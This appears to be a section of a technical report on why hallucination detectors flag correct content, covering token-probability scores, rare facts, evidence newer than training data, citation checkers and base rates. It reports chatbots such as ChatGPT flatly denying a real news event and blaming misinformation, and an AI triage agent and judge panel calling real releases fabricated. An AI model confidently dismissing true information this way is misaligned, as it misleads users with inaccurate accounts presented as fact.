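Token probabilities can show which word in a paragraph is wrong, while semantic entropy gives only one score for a whole set of answers. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) tests how well token probabilities do this on a dataset called HalluEntity. The dataset contains 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, which had already been split into short facts and labelled by annotators who checked them against Wikipedia. GPT-4o transferred these labels to the words in the biographies, and the researchers corrected its work. For example, in "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", the date is correct and the place is hallucinated.

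The result was 18,785 labelled units, which the paper calls entities although they include words like "he" and "on". About 15 percent are hallucinated. Seventeen other language models then computed five scores for each unit:

- Likelihood is the average of −log p over the unit's tokens.
- Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability at each position.
- CCP (claim-conditioned probability) uses an entailment model to discount alternatives that would not change the meaning.
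- SAR (shifting attention to relevance) gives more weight to a token if removing it changes the sentence's meaning.
- Focus scores only keywords, adjusts for how common each word is, and carries uncertainty forward from earlier words.

The table gives the results with Llama 3 8B at the threshold with the highest F1 for each score. The false positive rates, which the paper does not report, follow from precision, recall and the 15 percent base rate.

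| Score | AUROC | Precision | Recall | False positive rate (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.57 | 18% | 74% | 60% |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 17% | 86% | 76% |
| CCP | 0.57 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| SAR | 0.67 | 26% | 51% | 25% |
| Focus | 0.78 | 38% | 66% | 19% |

CCP flagged everything at its best threshold. Likelihood and entropy were little better, and even with Focus, 62 percent of the flags were wrong. Yeh and colleagues conclude that scores based on individual token probabilities over-predict hallucinations. The over-prediction is partly a result of how they chose the thresholds. When a score barely separates correct from incorrect content, F1 tends to be highest at a threshold that flags nearly everything. A stricter threshold would have produced fewer false positives but more misses. However, AUROC does not depend on the choice of threshold, and an AUROC of 0.57 is close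 to chance.

The likelihood detector tended to flag correct words at the beginnings of sentences, such as "Fernandinho began" in a footballer's biography. A sentence can begin in many ways, so any particular beginning has a low probability. But only 9 percent of the first six words of sentences were hallucinated, compared with 36 percent of the last six, where the detector missed more of the errors.

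Focus mostly flagged names. It ignored words like "is" and "to" but marked "American" and the film title "A Bronx Tale" as suspicious, although both were correct. Names deserve more scrutiny because 31 percent of the proper nouns were hallucinated, but the probabilities did little to distinguish these from the correct majority.

Using a larger model to compute the scores rarely helped. In most model families, the smaller and larger versions differed by less than 0.01. For all the results, ChatGPT wrote the biographies and other models computed the probabilities. A low probability therefore means that Llama, for example, would have been unlikely to write a word, though ChatGPT may have given it a high probability.

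### Rare facts

If probability partly reflects how often something appeared in a model's training data, a detector should wrongly flag correct statements most often when they concern little-known things. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in six models from 2023 and 2024. They asked the models who directed a film, who performed a song, and where a basketball player was born. They measured confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens, and estimated how well known an association was by counting the Wikipedia articles that mentioned both the subject of the question and the model's answer.

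For films and songs, confidence rose with this count, with correlations of 0.17 to 0.61 after controlling for how well known the subject and the answer were separately. Much of this reflects the difference between right and wrong answers. Among correct answers alone, the correlations were only 0.01 to 0.29. Ni and colleagues explain that the models mostly got well-known facts right and were confident about nearly all of them, which leaves little variation to measure. The data are therefore only weak direct evidence that models are less confident in correct answers when the facts are rare.

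In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked models about things that do not exist, rather than things that are real but rare. They recombined parts of real terms and names into 62,411 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Delta Air train crash", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A model passes if it declines to answer or says that it knows of no such thing. Many of the 23 models, including recent ones, often failed. Gemini 3.6 Flash, for example, answered 42 percent of questions about the meaning of invented terms as if the terms were real.

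Jung and Gonen's comparison with real concepts is more important for false positives. They selected rare concepts, with at most 15 occurrences in the document collection, and common ones, with at least 500. They compared how often eight models declined to answer questions about these and about nonexistent concepts, across four types of question and two sets of concepts. The rate for nonexistent concepts correlated at 0.78 with the rate for rare ones, but at only 0.31 with the rate for common ones. The models also declined in similar ways for rare and nonexistent concepts. Jung and Gonen sorted the refusals into five types, such as expressing uncertainty or suggesting a typo. The mix of types for rare concepts differed from the mix for nonexistent ones by a median of 9 percentage points, while each differed from the mix for common concepts by more than 40.

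A detector that treated a model's uncertainty as evidence of fabrication would therefore probably flag some real but rare diseases along with imaginary ones. The study did not test this directly, because it measured refusals rather than confidence scores or detectors. Correlated rates also aren't necessarily equal, and some models may show more uncertainty about invented terms than about rare ones. Jung and Gonen add that web search often helps models identify nonexistent concepts, although a rare term may return only a few results. A model's confidence is even less reliable for events after its training.

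### Confident errors

Familiarity can also make a model more confident in a wrong answer. In Ni and colleagues' data on films and songs, confidence in wrong answers was higher when the answer often appeared alongside the subject of the question, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.66. For instance, a model might name a film's producer instead of its director because many articles mention the producer alongside the film. The pattern did not hold for basketball players' birthplaces.

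Wrong answers can be more or less famous than the correct ones. ChatGPT's wrong birthplaces were typically better known than the correct ones, with a median of 186 Wikipedia language editions compared with 75. Its wrong film directors were typically less well known, with a median of 5 editions compared with 21 for the correct directors.

Ni and colleagues used these counts to correct the models' confidence. Average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254, and confidence came closer to accuracy overall. But correct answers about obscure subjects can also have low counts, so such a correction could lower confidence in true statements that a detector is already likely to flag.

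Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, found a similar problem in multiple-choice questions. They measured the fame of each option by its Wikipedia page views. Across 22 open models, average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 whether the chosen option was obscure or famous, while accuracy fell from 45 percent for obscure choices to 3 percent for famous ones. Well-calibrated confidence would have fallen too, although the drop in accuracy is partly a result of the test's design, because most right answers were obscure and some versions made every wrong option more famous than the right one.

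When Abdallah and colleagues replaced randomly chosen wrong options with famous ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy dropped from 65 to 59 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 63 to 55 percent. Some smaller models did no worse, perhaps because a very famous name can be easy to rule out.

A model can even confidently give a wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) took trivia questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six and put them in a different setting. In one version, a child needed help with a school project, and in another, a student called Bob was taking a test that he only needed to pass. The models then got some of the questions wrong. The team measured confidence in these answers by the probability of the first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy.

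The threshold for each measure was set to minimise the total number of wrong answers above it and correct answers below it. Even so, between 10 and 40 percent of the wrong answers were above the threshold, and many correct answers were below it. The same questions produced confident errors in both settings far more often than chance would predict, so these errors were not just noise. Errors became more confident after further training to follow instructions. About a fifth of the errors from one version of the Mistral model had a probability of at least 0.5 before this training, and about a fifth had a probability of at least 0.9 after it.

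The percentages apply only to errors on questions that the models could answer, and the team had chosen settings that provoked such errors. The models were also small ones from 2024. The study shows that models can make confident errors even when they know the answer, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

### Why moving the threshold does not help

Simhi and colleagues point out that a threshold strict enough to stop more of the confident errors would also reject more correct answers. The two questions from earlier show why. The ten correct primes have an entropy of 1.61 and the ten wrong seabird counts have an entropy of 0. A detector that flags everything above a threshold t has three possible outcomes:

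- If t is below 0, it flags both sets of answers.
- If t is at least 0 but below 1.61, it flags the correct primes and passes the wrong count.
- If t is 1.61 or more, it passes both.

No value of t passes the primes and flags the count, because the score ranks them in the wrong order. In a real dataset, the score ranks most pairs of correct and wrong answers in the right order, which is why these detectors are useful. But wherever a correct answer scores worse than a wrong one, any threshold flags the correct answer, passes the wrong one, or does both.

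Fixing both mistakes requires information that the score does not contain. Checking the seabird count requires a source. For the primes, a program could divide each answer by 2, 3 and 5, which is enough to identify every prime below 30.

### What a detector can learn from correct examples

Another option is to train a detector on examples. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, prove that the kind of example matters. Their mathematical setting has four main assumptions:

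- There is a list of possible worlds, and each world fixes which statements are true. The detector can look up whether a statement is true in any given world, but it doesn't know which world is the actual one.
- A language model is simply the set of statements that it can produce, with no prompts. It hallucinates if at least one of them is false in the actual world.
- The detector receives true statements one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats. Every true statement appears eventually. The detector can also check whether the model would produce a given statement.
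- After each statement, the detector gives a verdict on whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if its verdicts are all correct from some point on, however long that takes.

Even with error-free data and unlimited computing power, true statements alone are often not enough to detect hallucinations. An example can be adapted from an argument in E. Mark Gold's work on language learning in the 1960s. Suppose the only possible statements are "birds nest on the island in year 1", "in year 2" and so on. In one world the birds nest every year, and in each of the others they stop for good after some year. The model outputs the claim that they nest every year, so it hallucinates in every world except the first.

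Suppose the detector receives "year 1" over and over. If the birds stop after year 1, this sequence contains every true statement, so a successful detector must eventually report a hallucination. Once it does, the sequence switches to repeating "year 2" until the detector reports a hallucination again, then "year 3", and so on. The full sequence contains every year, so it is valid if the birds nest every year. The model makes no mistakes in that case, yet the detector has wrongly flagged it infinitely many times. A detector that stopped reporting hallucinations after, say, year 7 would avoid these false positives, but it would miss the error if the birds stop after year 7.

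The general theorem is that detection is possible exactly when a learner could eventually identify the actual world from true statements alone. True statements rule out any world in which one of them is false. They never rule out a larger world, in which they are all true along with other statements. A working detector could rule it out, because it would flag the extra statements if the larger world's statements were given to it as a model's output. Any working detector could therefore be used to identify the actual world, which Dana Angluin showed in 1980 to be impossible for most collections of worlds.

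Detection is possible for some infinite collections. Karbasi and colleagues give an example in which numbers stand for statements, and the true ones are the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on, depending on the world. They state that no detector exists for this collection, but this appears to be a mistake. The greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far eventually settles on the right value, and the detector then only has to look for outputs that are not multiples of it. The apparent mistake does not affect the theorem.

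Labelled errors make detection possible. In the second version of the problem, the detector receives every possible statement with a correct label, true or false. It can then report a hallucination once it sees a statement that is labelled false and that the model would produce. This rule never causes a false positive if the model makes no errors, and it eventually detects an error if the model makes one. In the bird example, the detector would report a hallucination after seeing "year 8: false".

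The theorem has limited relevance to real detectors. It requires a detector's verdicts to eventually become perfect, so a detector that was right 99 percent of the time forever would count as a failure. It also concerns whether a model ever produces a falsehood, not whether a particular claim is false. The negative result doesn't apply to many detectors, since developers usually train entailment models and internal-state probes on both positive and negative examples. Semantic entropy is not trained on either, and its false positives have the more ordinary causes described above.

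The positive result is also idealised. Its rule amounts to looking up the answer in a complete list of labelled statements, whereas a real detector has to judge claims that nobody has labelled. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector would need and whether it could still succeed if some labels were wrong.

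## Correct statements for which no evidence is found

A detector that searches the web for the count of 309 pairs may find nothing, because the seabird report could be the only document that contains it. Many detectors then label the claim unsupported, and a reader may conclude that the model invented it. Whether that conclusion is reasonable depends on how often the same search finds nothing for true claims.

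### What an empty search is worth

Suppose a language model makes 1,000 claims about well-known subjects, and 100 of them are false. A search finds nothing for 95 percent of the false claims. It also finds nothing for 5 percent of the true ones, since most well-known facts are easy to find. That makes 95 empty searches for false claims and 45 for true ones, so the probability that a claim with an empty search is false is

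95 / (95 + 45) = 68%.

Now suppose the model makes 1,000 claims about obscure subjects, such as bird counts on small islands. Again 100 are false, and again the search finds nothing for 95 percent of those. But it also finds nothing for 60 percent of the true claims, or 540 of them. The probability is now

95 / (95 + 540) = 15%.

These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a claim is false after an empty search as the odds beforehand multiplied by a ratio:

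P(nothing found | claim is false) / P(nothing found | claim is true).

An empty search is 19 times as likely for a false claim as for a true one when the claims are well known (0.95/0.05), but only 1.6 times as likely when they are obscure (0.95/0.60). If this ratio is 1, an empty search gives no information about whether the claim is true. If one claim in ten is false, an empty search makes a claim more likely false than true only when the search misses fewer than about 11 percent of true claims.

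Obscure claims may be false more often than well-known ones, which would make the flags more accurate. If 30 percent of the obscure claims were false, the probability that a flagged claim is false would be 40 percent, so most of the flags would still be wrong.

A detector that records failed searches as "not found" will flag more correct claims. Suppose the search engine doesn't respond to 30 percent of queries, regardless of whether the claim is true. For the well-known claims, the probability that a flagged claim is false then drops from 68 to 24 percent. A detector can avoid this by reporting failed searches separately as "not checked".

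### Claims newer than the evidence

Even a famous fact cannot be found in evidence that predates it. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was one of the best-known open problems in mathematics until 20 November 2026. On that day Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. One thought experiment is to ask how three detectors should treat the claim "the Riemann hypothesis was proved in November 2026".

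An LLM judge without search, trained on text up to early 2026, has no record of the proof. That record would be missing whether the claim was true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the absence is not evidence against the claim. The judge does have reason to doubt the claim initially, because the problem had remained unsolved for more than 160 years. The best verdict is "undetermined", perhaps with a note that the problem was open when the training data ended. A judge that has to choose between "true" and "false" will probably choose "false".

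The next detector compares the claim with an encyclopedia article from 2024 that describes the hypothesis as unsolved. The article doesn't support the claim, so a flag is correct if the standard is faithfulness to the article. But the article doesn't contradict the claim either, because it predates what happened in November 2026. An entailment model that ignores dates could easily treat "unsolved" and "proved" as a contradiction.

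A detector with current search should label the claim supported. It has to consider the dates of the pages it finds, because decades of older pages describe the problem as open. Such a proof would be widely reported, so if this detector searched in December 2026 and found no trace of one, the claim would almost certainly be false.

The three verdicts differ, but each is correct given the available evidence. The false positive occurs when someone reads "undetermined" or "not in this article" as "false".

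Chatbots have made this mistake with real events. In January 2026, the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Wired asked several chatbots about it within hours and published the results in *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, adds that ChatGPT blamed the "confusion" on sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity, a search-based chatbot, also got the news wrong. Claude first replied that the capture had not happened as of January 2025, when its training data ended, but then ran a search and summarised the news from ten sources.

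According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" for models whose training data stop at a fixed date. The cutoff explains why a model has no record of the event, but it doesn't justify flatly denying it. Claude's first reply was also wrong if read as a statement about the present, but it specified the date through which it applied.

These chatbots were answering a user, but similar errors occur when a model screens text. In *We Called a Real Release a Hallucination*, Alfred Churchill (2026) describes one at his small company, Workloft. An AI news filter had picked out a new specification from Anthropic for AI agents that operate laboratory equipment. The company's triage agent called the item a probable hallucination, partly because a detail about a quantum computer's laser seemed made up. Opening Anthropic's page was enough to confirm that the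 release was real.

The company's panel of LLM judges had earlier unanimously rejected a real research finding because its dates fell after their training data ended. Churchill reports that giving the judges the current date stopped such rejections, but he provides no counts, so the size of the effect is unknown. The remedy is plausible because a model given the current date can infer that an event may be too recent for its training data.

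### Evidence that arrives day by day

Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LiveFact*, built a test around this problem. They collected 737 news events from November 2025 and had a language model write 4,392 claims about them, which people then checked. About a third of the claims were true, a third false, and a third ambiguous. For each event, the team assembled the evidence available three days before the headline, on the day of the headline, and three days after. Reviewers decided which claims a human expert could settle with each of these three sets.

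| Evidence available | Can be confirmed | Can be refuted | Cannot be settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days before | 346 | 348 | 3,698 |
| On the day | 1,404 | 1,390 | 1,598 |
| Three days after | 1,460 | 1,443 | 1,489 |

The model had initially written 1,468 true claims and 1,451 false ones. If the reviewers changed few of those labels, the earliest evidence was insufficient for about 76 percent of each group. The ratio from Bayes' rule is therefore very close to 1, which means that missing evidence was almost useless for distinguishing true claims from false ones. A detector that treated missing evidence as a sign of falsehood would have flagged three quarters of the true claims. Six days later, the evidence settled nearly all of them.

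Xu and colleagues scored the verdicts of 22 language models both against the final truth and against what the available evidence justified. Under the first method, a model loses marks for answering "ambiguous" about a true claim even when the early evidence cannot settle it. With the earliest evidence, scores dropped under this method, but the stronger models' scores recovered under the second because they correctly answered "ambiguous". Some models can therefore identify when evidence is insufficient, but a detector with only two labels cannot report this.

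### Checking from memory and with search

Search gives a detector access to newer evidence, but it can also lead it to reject true claims it would have accepted from memory. *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (Yao, Sun and Xue, 2025) found this in a test of GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The researchers had GPT-4o write news stories from prompts with deliberate errors, such as a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts. They extracted 697 claims from the stories and checked each one themselves. GPT-4o then judged the claims twice, first from memory and then with up to five Google results per claim.

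| GPT-4o's verdict | True claims, from memory | True claims, with search | False claims, from memory | False claims, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 143 | 112 | 206 | 381 |
| Wrong | 4 | 24 | 29 | 68 |
| No verdict | 18 | 29 | 297 | 83 |

GPT-4o identified 39 percent of false claims from memory and 72 percent with search. From memory, it gave no verdict on most of the false claims it failed to identify. With search, the share of all claims without a verdict fell from 45 to 16 percent, but the share with wrong verdicts rose from 5 to 13 percent.

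Search made the results worse for true claims. The false positive rate rose from 2.4 to 14.5 percent, and more true claims ended up without a verdict, probably because many of the true claims were well-known background facts, such as a tennis player's nationality. GPT-4o already had these in its training data, so a search could add little except irrelevant pages. Yao and colleagues attribute 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts to irrelevant results, 27 to faulty reasoning and 10 to searches that returned nothing.

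Google returned nothing for 114 claims, and GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of them. In these cases, the prompt had a sentence introducing the search results, followed by an empty list. Yao and colleagues suggest that the empty list may have prompted the model to guess "false". Such guesses would often have been right in this test, because 532 of the 697 claims were false. In ordinary text, where most claims are true, the same guesses would produce far more false positives.

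GPT-4o also did worse on claims about obscure subjects. When it worked from memory, it gave a wrong verdict, faulty reasoning or no verdict for 80 percent of the claims from local news stories, compared with 39 percent of those from national and international stories. The local stories included details such as the venue of a free rave in Watertown, Massachusetts. Newer models have more knowledge and usually search better, so the rates will have changed, but searching still can't confirm a venue that no web page mentions.

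### How citation checkers handle missing papers

Language models sometimes cite papers that don't exist. Citation checkers try to detect such references in academic papers by searching for each cited work in databases or on the web. A flag can have serious consequences, since ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, may reject a paper over a single clearly fabricated reference.

GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text, has screened papers from two such conferences. Its checker flags every citation that it can't find online, and a person then reviews the flags. Esau, Shmatko and colleagues describe the first screening, from December 2025, in *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*. The checker scanned 300 of about 20,000 submissions and flagged at least one citation in 90 of them. Human reviewers confirmed a hallucinated citation in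 50 of those 90.

The reviewers did not confirm a hallucination in the other 40 papers. Some of these papers may still have contained faulty citations, because GPTZero uses a narrow definition of hallucination at this stage. A citation counts as hallucinated only if generative AI seems to have produced it by mixing or paraphrasing the details of real works. The definition excludes sources that nobody would expect to find online, such as a private letter, and citations whose title and authors clearly match a real work.

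GPTZero also advertises that its checker catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations, a broader category than hallucinated ones. That figure is recall, not precision. The company states only that the false positive rate is "higher" than the rate of misses, because the tool flags anything it can't verify online, including archival documents and unpublished works.

In January 2026, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues reported on 4,841 papers from NeurIPS, another leading conference, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*. They list 100 citations, in just over 50 papers, that human reviewers had confirmed as hallucinated, but they don't give the number of flags the reviewers rejected. One team whose paper was listed later supplied the real work it had meant to cite, which had a different title and mostly different authors from the printed citation. Edward Tian, the head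 of GPTZero, told Fortune (2026) that ICLR had hired the company to check future submissions.

RefChecker, a free tool, runs a second search before flagging a reference as fabricated. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) used it to check accepted papers from four conferences. They counted a reference as hallucinated only if the work did not exist or the author list was substantially wrong, not if the year or venue differed or a name varied slightly. By this definition, usually fewer than 1 percent of references were likely hallucinations, though about one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025 contained at least two of them.

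The tool's documentation, by Russinovich, in *RefChecker*, describes the procedure:

1. The program looks for the reference in five scholarly databases. It marks the reference for further checking if none of them has it, if fewer than 60 percent of the authors match (for references with at least three authors), or if a link or identifier is broken or leads to a different work.
2. A language model searches the web for a page dedicated to the cited work. A mention in another paper's reference list isn't enough.
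3. If the model finds such a page, the program compares the reference with the title, authors and year given there. This can clear a flag that arose because a database had returned a different edition or a similar title.

The second search should reduce false positives, since a work missing from five databases may still have a web page. But both searches rely on the inference that a work that can't be found probably doesn't exist. If the model finds no exact source, the program can label the reference a likely hallucination, even if it is a real paper that exists only in print.

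The inference is much safer when a complete list is available. In one example from the documentation, the program reports that a supposed paper is not in the 2019 proceedings of ICML, another machine learning conference. The proceedings should contain every paper presented there, so searching them would almost never miss a real one.

### How often citation checkers flag real references

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested RefChecker and four other tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked the references by hand and found that 71 were sound and 33 were hallucinated or otherwise problematic.

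| Tool | Sound references flagged (of 71) | False positive rate | Problematic references flagged (of 33) | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalluCiteChecker | 20 | 28% | 18 | 55% |
| Hallucinator | 28 | 39% | 29 | 88% |
| CheckIfExist | 34 | 48% | 31 | 94% |
| RefChecker | 36 | 51% | 32 | 97% |
| HalRef | 53 | 75% | 24 | 73% |

The two tools with the highest recall, RefChecker and CheckIfExist, flagged about half of the sound references. Badalova and Mayr attribute the tools' errors to causes including faulty extraction of references from PDFs, incomplete databases and sensitivity to formatting. The test is small, and its "problematic" category includes wrong DOIs (permanent identifiers for publications) and mismatched venues as well as hallucinated references. RefChecker also issues errors and warnings about references that it classifies as real. If Badalova and Mayr counted those as flags,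 RefChecker calls real works fabricated less often than the table suggests.

A larger test gives similar rates for two commercial systems. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected references from real manuscripts and labelled a reference genuine only if all its main details matched the scholarly record. According to The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*, GPT-5.2 flagged 1,380 of the 2,889 genuine references (48 percent) and GPTZero flagged 1,358 (47 percent). The team's own tool, also called CiteAudit, flagged 100 (3.5 percent), but the same team designed the test.

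GPT-5.2 made no such errors on another 3,586 genuine references, which the team took from official bibliographic records. Those entries were clean and complete, while references in manuscripts vary in format. This suggests that untidy formatting causes many false positives, although the works in one set may also be better known than those in the other. Shi and colleagues found that commercial models did not run traceable searches even when instructed to, so some of GPT-5.2's verdicts may have come from memory.

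In the same test, GPTZero detected 338 of 467 fake references from real manuscripts, or 72 percent. This is well below the advertised 99 percent, but the figures are not directly comparable because Shi and colleagues label a reference fake if any main detail is wrong, while GPTZero's definition of a hallucination excludes many such cases.

### Bad records, unusual names and unindexed works

Some false positives come from errors in the database, not in the reference. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026) examined 113,588 references in computing education papers published since 2021. Automated matching and some manual sorting left 464 suspicious references. The team searched for each one by hand and classified only 30 as hallucinated, using a strict definition that required provably false details.

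The team had earlier inspected 828 references whose authors did not seem to match the publisher's records. Most often, in 229 cases, the reference in the published PDF was correct but the publisher's copy of it was garbled. Another 188 were acceptable variants of real references, and 150 were reports by working groups and similar bodies, which people cite in many ways.

Special characters often caused the garbling. The surname "Chesñevar", for instance, became "Ches nevar" in the publisher's data. Denny and colleagues don't report a separate error rate for non-English references, but this problem is clearly more likely to affect authors with accented names. In a related example, the sample output in RefChecker's documentation shows an error because a paper cites "Minh-Thang Luong" and the database has "Thang Luong", two forms of the same researcher's name.

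Citations with corporate authors can also be hard to verify. In another sample line, the program reports that it could not verify "Llama guard (M. A. Research, 2024)". Llama Guard is a real safety model from Meta, and "M. A. Research" looks like "Meta AI Research" with the first two words shortened to initials, as if it were a person's name.

In January 2026, Kemal İlter reported in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* that 17 percent of the citations in 50 surveys of AI research led to no real work. In November he published a new version that withdrew the result. He had traced all 939 of these "phantom" citations and found that they were false positives, since none corresponded to a fabricated reference. Of these, 208 corresponded to no reference at all and were probably fragments of tables, captions and broken lines.

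The original program read citations from PDFs, where spaces between words often disappear. If a DOI ran into the web address after it, the program looked up the whole string as one DOI, found nothing, and labelled it hallucinated. The program also failed to extract any citations from 16 of the 50 papers.

For the new version, İlter read the references from the papers' source files and kept "not found" separate from "not checked". Of the 9,012 references that could be checked, he judged 13 (0.14 percent) to be fabricated. He prepared his verdicts with help from Claude, and no one else independently reviewed them, but the rate would have to be more than a hundred times too low to match the original figure.

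Even the improved program needed a person to interpret its results. It classified 49 references as either not found or carrying an identifier that belonged to a different work, but only 5 of these were fabricated. Manual review of all 326 doubtful references found 19 real works missing from the databases and 79 items such as blog posts, technical reports and theses, which scholarly databases often omit.

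The other eight fabricated references fell outside those two categories because their titles resembled those of real papers. Two of the thirteen had the correct identifier of the paper whose details they distorted. Finding a match therefore does not prove that a reference is genuine, and a checker that accepts partial matches to avoid false positives will miss some fabrications.

Researchers can estimate how common fabricated references are without judging each one. Badalova and Mayr describe a 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues that used papers written before language models came into wide use as a baseline. Some references in those papers also can't be found in any database, but chatbots can't have invented them, so their share is an estimate of how often a search misses real works. Zhao and colleagues subtracted it from the share of untraceable references in recent papers and attributed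 the excess to hallucination. For 2025, the excess ranged from 0.21 percent of references on bioRxiv, a repository of biology papers, to 1.91 percent on SSRN, which mainly covers the social sciences.

This method assumes that real references have not become harder to find. If authors cite more blog posts and software documentation than they used to, some of the excess references are real. The method also can't show whether a particular reference is real, so an editor with a flagged paper still has to look for the cited work.

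## How many flags are wrong: thresholds and base rates

An editor who receives a flagged paper needs to know how likely the flag is to be right. This probability, called the detector's precision, depends on how common hallucinations are as well as on the detector's error rates.

### From error rates to precision

Let r be the recall, f the false positive rate and b the base rate. Among N outputs, bN are hallucinated, and the detector flags rbN of those. The other (1 − b)N are correct, and it wrongly flags f(1 − b)N of them. Dividing the right flags by all the flags cancels N and leaves

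precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

Suppose a detector has 90 percent recall and a 5 percent false positive rate. The table shows its results on 10,000 outputs at two base rates.

| | Base rate 35% | Base rate 1.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated outputs | 3,500 | 170 |
| Right flags | 3,150 | 153 |
| Wrong flags | 325 | 492 |
| Precision | 91% | 24% |

The detector is the same in both columns, but at the lower base rate there are far fewer hallucinations to find and many more correct outputs that it could wrongly flag. For half its flags to be right, its false positive rate f has to equal rb/(1 − b), where r is the recall and b is the base rate. With a base rate of 1.7 percent and a recall of 90 percent, f is about 1.6 percent.

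Recall alone is weak evidence of precision. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a citation checker that flagged 94 of 100 references known to be fake. The test included no genuine references, so the false positive rate is unknown, and a program that flagged every reference would have scored 100 out of 100.

### Twenty errors in 1,161 peer reviews

The base rate of 1.7 percent comes from *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which studied the reviews that researchers write of papers submitted to conferences. It counts a claim in a review as hallucinated if the paper contradicts or does not support it, even if a person wrote the claim. For example, one reviewer wrote that a paper used the language model Phi-3 when it had used Phi-2. Two experts compared 1,161 real reviews from NeurIPS 2024 with the papers and found 20 hallucinations.

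Twenty errors are too few to train a detector, so the team had a language model insert errors into human-written reviews from another conference, ICLR. They trained two Qwen models on the altered reviews and tested them, along with several models without this training, on the real NeurIPS reviews. The precision figures below are calculated from the published counts.

| Detector | Hallucinations found (of 20) | Correct reviews flagged (of 1,141) | False positive rate | Precision |
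|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 3 | 0.3% | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on synthetic errors | 20 | 252 | 22.1% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on synthetic errors | 16 | 264 | 23.1% | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 19 | 337 | 29.5% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20 | 376 | 33.0% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 14 | 388 | 34.0% | 3% |

On real reviews, the trained Qwen3-32B found every hallucination, but 252 of its 272 flags were wrong, a precision of about 7 percent. On NeurIPS reviews with inserted errors, its precision had been 87 percent. The published rates for that test imply that about half the reviews contained an error and that the false positive rate was about 13 percent. With the same recall and false positive rate, precision at the real reviews' base rate of 1.7 percent would have been about 10 percent. The lower base rate therefore explains most of the drop in precision, and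 the higher false positive rate on real reviews explains the rest.

The team got a similar result in a separate check, when it ran a trained detector on 13,803 NeurIPS reviews and inspected 200 consecutive flags. Of these, 11 (5.5 percent) were right. Some of the false positives were exaggerated claims that reviewers had quoted from the papers under review.

A detector can have high precision even when the base rate is low. Claude Opus 4.7's false positive rate was low enough that 17 of its 20 flags were right. Its recall and precision are rough estimates because there were so few hallucinations, and the experts may have missed some errors that the detectors flagged. But the gap between 3 wrong flags and 252 is far too large to be chance.

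### What AUROC and balanced accuracy leave out

Balanced accuracy and AUROC don't depend on the share of outputs that are hallucinated, so they don't show this problem. The detector in the first table has a balanced accuracy of 92.5 percent in both columns, but its precision is 91 percent in one and 24 percent in the other.

Even at the same base rate, two imaginary detectors can have the same AUROC of 0.8 and make very different errors:

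- Detector X scores 60 percent of hallucinations above every correct output. It cannot distinguish the other 40 percent of hallucinations from correct outputs.
- Detector Y scores 60 percent of correct outputs below every hallucination. It cannot distinguish the other 40 percent of correct outputs from hallucinations.

The two detectors differ in their false positive rate at 95 percent recall, which is the share of correct outputs a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95 percent of hallucinations. Detector X has to catch 35 of every 40 hallucinations that it can't distinguish from correct outputs, so it also flags 35/40, or 87.5 percent, of the correct outputs. Detector Y flags only 95 percent of the 40 percent of correct outputs it confuses with hallucinations, which is 38 percent of all correct outputs. This measure doesn't depend on the base rate either, but a reader who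 knows the base rate can use it to calculate precision. At a base rate of 1.7 percent, precision would be about 2 percent for X and 4 percent for Y.

Detector Y is better for someone who has to catch nearly every hallucination, but X is better for someone who can't tolerate wrong flags. At a stricter threshold, X catches 60 percent of hallucinations with no false positives, while Y must flag 24 percent of correct outputs to catch as many. When wrong flags are unacceptable, recall at a low false positive rate, such as 1 percent, is more informative than AUROC. *OpenHalDet* ranks its detectors mainly by AUROC. One of the best, a probe called PRISM, scored 0.82 on question answering with a Llama model, but that score alone doesn't show whether PRISM is more like X or Y.

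### How errors add up over a long response

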